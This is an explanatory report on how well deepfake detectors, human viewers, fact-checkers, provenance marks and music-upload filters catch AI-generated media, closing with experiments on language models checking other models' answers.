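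### The 2020 challenge

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran with several partners, was an early large test of detectors on unfamiliar fakes. Its dataset contained 104,500 fake clips and 23,654 real ones, mostly of paid actors. The best entry on the public test set got about 83% of clips right. The winner got about 65% right on a hidden test set that included videos from the internet.

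Detectors have since become much better at catching these fakes. By 2026, one company's video detector had reached an AUC of 0.947 on about 1,000 of the challenge's clips. But forgers have also adopted newer software since 2019, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector can catch current deepfakes.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from media that circulated online in 2024. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages, though nearly 79% is in English. Some items came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious files. Others were posts on X that readers had flagged as possibly manipulated. People mostly submit files they can't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to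 classify than a random sample of online media.

Seven people labelled the files. They searched for the original source, read reports by fact-checkers and looked for signs such as fingers that merged or lips that didn't quite match the speech. They left out anything they couldn't decide on, which must have removed some of the hardest cases. They also left out pictures and videos without realistic faces.

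Some of the audio labels depended partly on commercial detectors, which probably inflates the scores of commercial audio detectors. A voice with no traceable source could come from a generator or a good impressionist, so the team labelled such a recording fake only if something about it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

Chandra and colleagues ran nine open-source detectors on the collection, three for each kind of media, and compared the results with each detector's score on the data its developers had used. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%.

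| Detector | Media | AUC on original test | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
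| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

(The paper's main table gives 0.73 for the retrained NPR. Its supplement gives 0.55, which fits the averages in the text better.)

The video detectors have an average AUC of 0.93 on their original tests and 0.55 on this one. The averages are 1.00 and 0.51 for audio, and 0.97 and 0.54 for images. Guessing gives 0.5, so the detectors do little better than chance on this test. For video, the paper's text reports a 50% fall in AUC and a 57.6% gain from retraining, but its tables show smaller changes of about 41% and 27%.

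The detectors still performed well at their old task. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.953 for FTCN on a set of face swaps from 2019, but the same detector did no better than guessing on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

Retraining helped the audio detectors most, though they may partly have learned to imitate the commercial detectors used for some of the labels. It hardly helped the image detectors, perhaps because there were fewer than 1,200 images to train on. The retrained UFD labelled every image fake, which was correct for 63% of them.

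The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. The best models correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images, though the supplement lists another image model with 86%. Based on its published precision and recall, the image model with 82% accuracy wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine images and missed 29% of the fakes.

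Chandra and colleagues estimate, but did not measure, that human analysts would get at least 90% right. The leader of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the files and disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images, mostly over whether to call a file "unknown". Two people following the same guidelines can agree and both be wrong. The analysts could also look up where a file came from, whereas the detectors had only its content. Part of the gap between 82% and 90% may therefore come from this extra information rather than from better judgement of the content.

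### What newer tests count as unfamiliar

A detector can do well on new data for several reasons, so it matters what was new about the data. In *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints*, Ahmad, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a detector on videos from three face-manipulation programs. It reached an AUC of 0.998 on new videos from the same programs. They then tested it on datasets from other programs and concluded that its recognition of real video carried over but its recognition of fakes did not.

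The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. On uncompressed videos from a dataset called DFDM, the detector passed 99.2% of real clips, but it also passed 98.7% of fakes. A program that labelled everything "real" would pass every real clip. The AUC was 0.496, so the detector's scores separated real clips from fakes no better than chance. On another dataset, LAV-DF, the detector recognised only 63.2% of real clips. It passed 99.1% of the real clips in a third dataset, DF-TIMIT, but its training set had included real clips from DF-TIMIT.

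In *VIGIL*, Li, Xu and Chen (2026) trained their detector on fakes from only three generators, two that create whole images and one that swaps faces. They then tested it more gradually, on five levels of unfamiliar material.

| Level | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New faces from the three training generators | 98.6% |
| 2 | Other generators of related designs | 96.7% |
| 3 | Generators of different designs, including Sora 2 and Veo 3 | 95.5% |
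| 4 | Real photographs with local edits or AI restoration | 89.5% |
| 5 | Images from social media and other outside collections | 86.0% |

This detector's accuracy fell by only about three percentage points on output from new generators. It fell further on small edits, where most of the picture is genuine, and on outside collections, where it ranged from 72.2% to 92.4%. One of the four collections at level 5 is the dataset from the 2020 challenge, which researchers made for that challenge using actors. Chandra and colleagues don't class it as media found in the wild, so the 86.0% doesn't purely measure accuracy on what people see online.

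Li and colleagues also tested general-purpose AI models without special training. GPT-5.5 averaged 72.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 75.0%, compared with 93.1% for VIGIL. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

TwinD, published in November 2026, gives the best evidence so far that a detector can detect fakes from new generators. Yermakov and colleagues trained it on FaceForensics++, the decoded frames and the artificial seams described earlier. They gave each fake the same blur, rotation and compression as the genuine frame it came from, so only the manipulation differed. On 17 generators absent from the training data, TwinD's mean AUC was 0.956 and its lowest was 0.888. The best earlier detector, by the same team, averaged 0.208 less.

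"Absent" means that TwinD had not trained on fakes from those generators. None of the open-source ones uses the decoder that Yermakov and colleagues used to make their training frames. The four commercial generators' decoders are not publicly known, so one of them could be similar to it. Still, the result doesn't depend much on which decoder is used for training. When the team repeated the training with four other decoders, the average fell by 0.033 to 0.062, but TwinD stayed far ahead of earlier detectors.

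The improvement also shows that the older detectors had been missing evidence in the videos. A theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues implies that an AUC of 0.956 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.70 between the real and fake videos.

It is still unknown whether the gain holds for media collected in the wild. TwinD's 19 test datasets don't include Deepfake-Eval-2024. The average over 17 generators comes from three datasets that record which generator made each fake, information that is missing for most deepfakes on social media. The team also left out videos with very small faces. Adding noise to the test images or shrinking them narrowed TwinD's lead over the earlier detectors, and at the strongest noise the best of those detectors matched TwinD.

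In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a recent system on Deepfake-Eval-2024. They work for BitMind, which sells the system. Its April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial models of December 2024. The difference for images is within the margin of error. This is a small gain in 16 months, though one vendor's product can't represent the whole field. The same image model scored 0.9999 on GenImage, a popular benchmark of generated pictures, which leaves almost no room for improvement there.

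### New generators

Deepfake-Eval-2024 differs from older benchmarks in its generators, the condition of its files and the kinds of scene it shows, so we can't tell from a low score which difference caused it. Other experiments change one thing at a time.

*UniGADD* (Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov, 2026) used a collection of images from 16 generators and left one generator out of the training set at a time. All the real images stayed in the training set, so only the generator was new. A simple classifier, built on features from a general image model, was about 91% accurate on the generators it had trained on and 54% accurate on the one left out. Most of the paper's own detector's scores on the left-out generator were above 80%, but it scored 74% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the closely related version 1.5 was still in the training set.

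Keeping the real images in training isolates the effect of new generators, but it also makes the test easy overall, because in practice a detector also has to classify real photographs unlike any it was trained on.

BitMind's image detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators. Its lowest AUC was 0.856, on Hourglass, which creates pixels directly without the usual kind of decoder. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on decoder patterns, which may explain why some new generators are harder to detect. But they note that it easily catches some other generators that have no such decoder.

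Regular retraining can narrow these gaps. Miyachi and Uys ran three dated versions of the system on the same images from recent generators. The AUC was 0.842 for the November 2025 version, 0.891 for January and 0.902 for April. The later versions had trained on other images from the same generators, so this measures how well the company updates its detector for known generators, not how well a detector works on images from new ones. The design of the system may also have changed between versions.

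Audio detectors have had fewer such tests. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the main audio benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no audio from the newest speech generators of 2024 and 2025.

### Changed files

People crop, shrink and recompress files as they share them. Researchers can isolate the effect of these changes on a detector by testing it on the same images with and without them. A benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub does this with face swaps. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's detector on the benchmark and compared its AUCs with published AUCs for older detectors, including SBI and MAT.

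| Detector | Original files | Shrunk | Compressed | Enhanced with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.857 | 0.361 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| MAT | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| BitMind | 0.936 | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.996 |

SBI performed well on the original images but worse than guessing when they were shrunk to 128 pixels. MAT did slightly better on the shrunken images, so the effect of shrinking depends on the detector. Enhancing the images made the fakes easier for BitMind's system to detect, perhaps because the enhancing tool is itself a neural network that leaves traces.

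In a similar test, VIGIL's accuracy dropped only from 93.1% to 90.3% under fairly strong JPEG compression and to 87.4% under heavy blur. In the same test, the accuracy of the older detector C2P-CLIP fell from 72.2% to 52.8% under compression so light that most people wouldn't notice it.

Compression can also shift all of a detector's scores together. Ahmad and colleagues' detector labelled nearly all the uncompressed DFDM videos real, but on a moderately compressed version of the dataset it labelled nearly all of them fake, including 99.2% of the real clips. Its AUC was 0.496 on both versions.

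A detector that ranks files well can have a high AUC despite a shift like this. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores every fake 0.9 and every real image 0.8. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it calls every image fake. Moving the cut-off to 0.85 would fix this, but finding the right cut-off requires labelled examples of the new files.

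Deepfake-Eval-2024 also suggests that ordinary editing helps fakes evade detection. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 18 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music, and their miss rate was 26 points higher. Forgers often add music anyway. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Sumsub test because the clips with and without music were different recordings.

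### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a clue that separates real from fake in one dataset but has nothing to do with forgery. If all genuine photographs in a benchmark were JPEG files and all generated ones were PNG files, a detector that recognised only traces of JPEG compression would get a perfect score. It would fail on social media, where platforms recompress almost everything.

Miyachi and Uys mention a later analysis of GenImage, which found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted the benchmark's results. Their own score of 0.9999 on GenImage is therefore hard to interpret.

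A good way to isolate shortcuts is to give the real and fake files the same format, size and compression, then retrain and retest the detector. If its scores change, it was using those differences. None of the experiments with new generators or changed files does this. TwinD's matched pairs remove many shortcuts from its training data, but Yermakov and colleagues didn't report results without them, so their results don't show how much the matching contributes.

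Ahmad and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that their network was detecting fakes by something shallower than the traces of particular programs. When they stopped training it to name the program behind each fake, it could no longer do so, yet it still told real from fake with 98.3% accuracy on the dataset it was trained on. But it could equally have been using a real trace that all three programs share.

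In TwinD's comparison with older detectors, AlignedForensics had an AUC of about 0.06 on videos from a generator called FantasyTalking. It separated real videos from generated ones almost perfectly but in reverse, giving the real videos the higher fake scores. It may have been reacting to some other difference between them, such as compression, though nobody has tested this.

A detector's errors can have more than one cause. Two of the open-source video detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were 21.3 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Sora. Retraining on other such videos narrowed the gap to 5.4 points, which suggests that unfamiliar generators caused much of it. Retraining did not bring a similar improvement on videos with altered objects or places but unaltered faces. These detectors look for fake faces, so more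 training examples may not be enough to make them detect other changes.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks rarely report what checking costs. Running a detector is very cheap. TwinD processes about 1,000 frames a second on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly 30 videos a second at 32 frames each. If the processor costs $2 an hour, a dollar covers more than 50,000 videos, not counting opening the files and finding the faces. Commercial services charge much more. Chandra and colleagues couldn't afford to run all 22 commercial models on the whole collection, so they ran only the best three for each kind of media.

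Benchmark scores don't include the extra work that a detector's errors create. If the detector misses too many fakes, people have to examine the files it passes as well as those it flags, and someone has to keep finding and labelling new fakes to retrain it.

The share of fakes in a benchmark is also artificial. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, 61% of the images are fake. BitMind's image detector caught 58% of them when set to flag 1% of genuine images, so about 99% of the images it flagged were fake. If a platform received a million photographs, of which 1,000 were fake, a detector with the same error rates would catch 580 fakes and wrongly flag 9,990 genuine photographs. Only about 5% of the photographs it flagged would be fake. For video, the detector caught 24% of fakes at the same false alarm rate.

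A fixed collection also can't show how producers will respond to a detector. A forger with access to the detector can try many versions of a fake and post one that passes. The RAID benchmark partly tests for this by adding small changes to images, designed to fool seven detectors that don't include BitMind's. BitMind's AUC still fell from 0.969 on the original images to 0.695 under the strongest changes, and the share of fakes it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 71% to 11%. A forger who could test fakes directly against BitMind's detector might do better.

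BitMind also runs a continuous contest that pays people for generated media that fools its current detectors. In late June and early July 2026, BitMind's April system caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos that contestants submitted. The contest contains no genuine media, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

Forgers could use a published benchmark to practise evading detection. Until May 2027, Chandra and colleagues are sharing Deepfake-Eval-2024 only with people they can verify as researchers or as working on detection. They expect generators will have changed so much by then that the benchmark will be of little use to forgers.

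## Detecting fakes outside the laboratory

Most people who see a suspicious clip online have no detector, and without one they do little better than guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% |
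| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% |
| All | 55.5% | 49–62% |

Every interval includes 50%, hence the preprint's title, *As good as chance*. The overall interval also includes 60%, so people may have a slight ability to spot fakes. Feedback training, AI support and similar help raised accuracy to about 65%.

Newer results fall in the same range. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who got 62% right. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% accuracy for portraits. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short silent clips, half of them real, and the viewers got 60% right. They recognised 79% of the clips made by animating a still picture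 as fake, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 made from a written description. They also mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time. Each technique had only six clips, though, and the designers had picked the best of several attempts.

Forgers can pick their best attempts too. In an experiment with 50,444 participants, Hullman and Groh found that this selection and the time people have to look both affect how well they spot AI images. Participants in these studies also know to look for fakes, while someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for them. On the other hand, participants lack information that people normally have, such as who posted a picture and what other pictures show of the same event.

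### Detection tools on political and war images

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents since 2018, mostly in the United States. About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled everything "fake" would score well. The table compares such a program with some of the commercial tools as they stood in September 2025. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and miss rates.

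| Tool | Media | Correct | Fakes missed | Genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 93.5% | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 89.2% | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | Images | 83.6% | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Always "fake" | Images | 86.2% | 0% | 32 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 75.1% | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | Videos | 44.5% | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |
| Always "fake" | Videos | 81.5% | 0% | 32 of 32 |

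The best tools for detecting fake images were useful. On video, all three commercial tools classified fewer items correctly than a program that always answers "fake". Hive missed two thirds of the fake videos, and AI or Not flagged more than half of the genuine ones as fake.

GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the best AUC on video, 0.853. Lin and colleagues suggest that models like this gain from searching online. Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on some of the items, so a model that can search may simply have found the answer.

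NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a smaller audit in spring 2026, reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). The auditors used AI to make two edited copies of each of 15 genuine photographs connected with the Iran war. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

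| Tool | Genuine photos flagged | Heavy edits caught | Light edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 27% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result both as nine images and as 73%, which would be eleven.)

The two tools that flagged no genuine photographs also missed the largest number of heavy edits. Fifteen genuine photographs are too few to show that a tool's false alarm rate is low, because a tool that wrongly flags one in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. The light edits have no correct answer to score the tools against, because nobody has settled whether a real photograph with AI-improved lighting counts as AI-generated.

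The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detection tools, which did better on real images than on fake ones. War photographs may have been harder to classify because, as ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard, pictures from conflict zones often have the blur, high contrast and odd lighting that detectors associate with AI.

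### One altered photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest in a Minnesota church. The White House then posted a photograph on X showing her sobbing as an officer led her away. Several newsrooms checked the photograph. They examined the evidence in different orders, but their reports show what each kind contributed.

One step was to look for the source. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search tools and found posts by Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, in which Levy Armstrong's face was calm. Noem posted her version at 10:21 a.m. and the White House posted its version at 10:54, according to Thompson's *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (2026).

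Thompson, who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, then laid one picture over the other. The background, the officer's body and the pixelated blur over the officer's face were the same in both. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* points out that the officer's badge and the lights behind the curtain hadn't moved either. Two photographs taken moments apart would have differed in such details, so both versions must come from the same shot. The overlay doesn't show which face is real. Noem posted her version first, which suggests that it has the real face, though somebody could publish an edited version before the original.

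Witnesses settled whether Levy Armstrong had cried during her arrest. Her lawyer, who was there, said she was calm. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the next day she released her husband's video of the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that she never appears to cry. When reporters asked the White House about the edited image, a spokesman didn't deny the edit and replied that "the memes will continue".

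Examining the file itself gave the least consistent evidence. The Intercept used SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden marks that its AI tools leave in pictures. The first check indicated that Google's AI had altered the photograph, but a later one labelled the same picture authentic. Google couldn't explain the difference, and The Intercept changed its headline. A detector from the company Resemble.AI correctly separated the two versions, but most of the tools in The New York Times' larger test labelled the altered one real.

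Thompson added the White House's reply to her article at 3:32 p.m. Eastern time, so the original version was online within 4 hours and 38 minutes of the fake. That is elapsed time, and nobody recorded how many hours the work took. X had counted about 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

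The fake would have taken almost no effort to make. EFF, a digital rights group, cites New York Times reporters who got nearly identical pictures by asking Gemini and Grok. A request like that usually takes about a minute, so checking the fake took up to a few hundred times as long as making it. This was an easy case, because a cabinet member had published the original half an hour earlier. Checking is harder when a model has generated the whole scene, because there is no original to find.

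### Evidence from outside the file

Context has also exposed fakes in fraud cases. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes three in which automated analysis of the media played no part. At Ferrari, an executive stopped someone impersonating the chief executive by asking a personal question that only the real one could answer. A British energy firm lost €220,000 to a cloned voice before a follow-up call raised suspicion. An employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25.5 million after a video call with several deepfaked colleagues, and the company discovered the fraud weeks later when it reconciled its accounts.

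The question asked at Ferrari took seconds and exposed the fake, while Arup discovered the fraud from its accounts only after the money had gone. Detectors may also stop some frauds that the public never hears about, because a bank has little reason to announce that its software blocked a cloned voice.

The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a team of experts who examine suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes its cases. One video of an air strike on Tehran was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage, and re-recording the footage had destroyed many of the traces that detectors need. In Georgia, a video used as evidence against protesters triggered a false alarm because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. Human experts recognised these as ordinary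 annotations. In another case, a linguist used speech rhythms and grammar to help confirm that a recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, was authentic.

Confirming that something is genuine is often harder than showing that it is fake. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to present evidence for this. Finding no signs of fakery doesn't prove that a video is real, just as finding no flaws in a program doesn't prove that it has none.

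Outside evidence can show that a detector is wrong. In 2026, social media users claimed that a video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café was AI-generated, citing a score of 96.9% from the detector Hive. Other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was real. According to Blachez and colleagues, a filter or light edit had apparently caused the detector's error.

### Accusing a writer

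A text, unlike a filmed event, usually has no second recording to check it against. OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Readers also do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of how well people detect AI text, including one in which 151 consumers judged whether restaurant reviews were AI-written and got 53.2% right.

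Companies now advertise much lower error rates. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, says its false alarm rate is below 1%. But Mike Perkins, a professor who has studied text detectors, told The New York Times that they were unreliable.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would flag 100 of 10,000 honest essays. The scan itself costs almost nothing, but at two staff hours per case, the university would spend 200 hours investigating students who did nothing wrong. False accusations also harm the students, whose best defence is usually context, such as earlier drafts or the document's editing history.

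### Deezer's music detector

The music streaming service Deezer automatically detects AI-generated music on a very large scale. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer's software labels these tracks and excludes them from recommendations, with over 42 million excluded so far. Listening to one day's AI tracks would take 4,500 hours at three minutes per track.

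Listening wouldn't help much in detecting AI music. Deezer (2025) commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, and Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* reports that 97% of listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. The 97% is the share of people who failed to tell them apart, so it doesn't mean 97% of their judgements were wrong.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained classifiers to separate real recordings from artificial reconstructions of real audio, much as TwinD's developers later did with video frames. They reported 99.8% accuracy in tests, but warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could cause problems. If the deployed tool wrongly flagged 0.2% of human-made tracks, and 90,000 such tracks arrived in a day, it would mislabel about 180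 of them.

The tool probably succeeds in large part because a few known generators make most of the music. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the tool detects only songs from certain generators, as Deezer has acknowledged, so uploaders can evade it by using others. Nobody outside the company can say how many do, because the figure of 90,000 tracks a day includes only those the tool detected.

Deezer has other advantages over a fact-checker. It receives the uploaded file itself, whereas a fact-checker may get a recording of a recording. Many uploaders want money from fake plays, and Wendel estimates that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Someone who floods the service with cheap tracks has little reason to disguise each one carefully. AI tracks are also so common among uploads that most labels are correct if the false alarm rate is low, which wouldn't be true of news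 photographs.

The result may not hold for music in other settings. *ArtifactBench* (2026) cites evidence of a further gap on audio from real television broadcasts. It also warns against comparing the published scores of music detectors, because their developers used different clip lengths and training data.

### Signed files and watermarks

A checker can look for a mark that the producer added on purpose, rather than for accidental traces. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for this, and files that follow it carry "content credentials". According to *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026), the camera or editing program records statements about the file, such as which device took the picture and what edits followed. It combines them into a claim and adds a digital signature. The record also contains a hash, or fingerprint, of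 the file's contents.

The checker recalculates the hash and verifies the signature, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second for a photograph. If anybody has changed the picture since it was signed, the hash won't match. The checker still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A valid signature on the White House's picture would have proved who published it, which everyone already knew. A camera's signature on the original would have been much more useful, because it could have shown which face the camera recorded.

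Platforms often re-encode uploaded files, which can strip the record or break the match. The standard therefore also allows looser links, such as invisible watermarks, that let a checker find the record again.

Google's AI tools embed a faint watermark called SynthID in what they produce, and a detector searches for it. Veo 3 adds this watermark to its videos, so a SynthID check might well have identified the clips that fooled most of Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers. But editing can weaken the watermark, and The Intercept's contradictory results show that checking for it can be less dependable than verifying a signature. The check also can't identify fakes from generators that don't use the watermark.

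A missing mark proves very little at present. If 5% of genuine photographs carry credentials and fakes never do, a fake is only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as likely as a genuine photograph to lack them. If 95% of genuine photographs carried credentials, a fake would be 20 times as likely to lack them, and a missing credential would be a good reason for suspicion.

Adoption is far below that level. Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked over 10 billion pieces of content, but that figure covers only Google's part of the market. At the end of 2025, Wojciak and anlen described provenance as far from widely or consistently adopted. The New York Times reported in early 2026 that social media companies had labelled few of the fake videos that spread after OpenAI released its Sora app.

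### Fakes that nobody counts

Every field study starts from items that somebody noticed. WITNESS receives files that already look suspicious to a journalist. Lin and colleagues and Deepfake-Eval-2024 both left out cases whose authenticity seemed too hard to determine. A fake that convinces everyone is either missing from the databases or recorded as genuine, so the published miss rates are probably too low for the best fakes. A list of successful checks also can't show how often checking context works, because nobody lists the fakes for which no witness came forward.

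Two teams working independently could partly estimate how many fakes go undetected. Suppose both check the same day's posts, and one finds 60 fakes and the other 50, with 30 in common. The second team caught half of what the first one found. If it caught half of all the fakes, there were about 100, and 20 escaped both teams. But this assumes the fakes are all about equally easy to catch. If some are good enough to fool both teams every time, the estimate leaves them out.

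A platform can also plant its own fakes and count how many its detector catches. Deezer could do this with tracks from any generator it can access. This would measure the detector's miss rate for that generator, but not for generators Deezer doesn't know about.

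## Experiments in which models check model answers

Language models now check a great deal of other models' work, including answers that developers want to train on. Researchers can test these checks thousands of times at little cost, so the evidence is more systematic than records from software projects or newsrooms.

### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. The two are hard to compare directly. If half the answers being judged are right, random guessing gives 50% accuracy at judging but almost 0% at solving maths problems. So 60% accuracy at judging may take less skill than 40% accuracy at solving.

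In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model answers each problem many times and then checks its own answers. The gap in the title is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and accepts 50, of which 30 are right. Checking raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. If the model had accepted answers at random, the gap would be about zero.

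This is why choosing among several answers is the usual test of a checker. It shows how much checking adds to what the producer can already do, and it matches how people use checkers in practice. A checker's score can't exceed coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the answers is right, because even a perfect checker can't pick a right answer if there isn't one.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models in several open families. On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. With some checking prompts, the gain from checking, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. When one model checked another's answers, the gain increased with the size of the checker and decreased with the size of the model that produced the answers.

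More surprisingly, most models gained nothing from checking their own Sudoku solutions, even to small 4 × 4 puzzles, although Sudoku is one of Wei's examples of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) solved 2% of the puzzles, and checking didn't help. The 72-billion version solved 9%, and 26% of the answers it accepted after checking were right. A short program could have checked every grid without error. A fast checking procedure exists for every problem in NP, but a language model still has to carry it out correctly.

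### Models that correct themselves

Early work gave reasons to doubt that models could judge their own output. In 2023, Peter West and colleagues described cases in which models seemed better at producing work than at judging it, and called this the generative AI paradox. Around the same time, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models told to review their reasoning without outside feedback often ended up with worse answers (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*).

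False alarms are one way that reviewing its own answers can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, then rewrites the answers it doubts, which include 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. If it fixes 3 of the wrong answers and spoils 6 of the right ones, its score falls to 77, even though it was more than three times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one.

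Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that check their work and backtrack before they give an answer. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out that users can't control how much of this hidden reasoning goes into checking, and that researchers don't yet understand it well. Experiments with a separate checker therefore measure what another check adds to an answer that the first model may already have checked several times.

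A model can also learn from its own checks. Song and colleagues retrained models on the answers the models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' single answers became more accurate, but a large batch of attempts became less likely to contain a correct one. The models may have rejected rare correct answers and so learned to stop giving them.

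### When a checker helps

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these experiments. It used 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text or a scientific question. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each answered every problem 64 times, and the paper defines a problem's difficulty as the share of all these answers that were wrong. Each model then checked a sample of all the models' answers, with four right and four wrong per problem where possible.

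The checkers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they accepted wrong ones. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. Of the written checks that rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% contained a mistake of this kind.

The producer's strength mainly affected misses, where the checker accepts a wrong answer. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas a strong model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the rise. If a right answer is marked wrong in the key, accepting it counts as a miss,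 and strong models probably give more such answers. But when Zhou and colleagues had another model look for obvious errors in the solutions, it found fewer in those from stronger producers.

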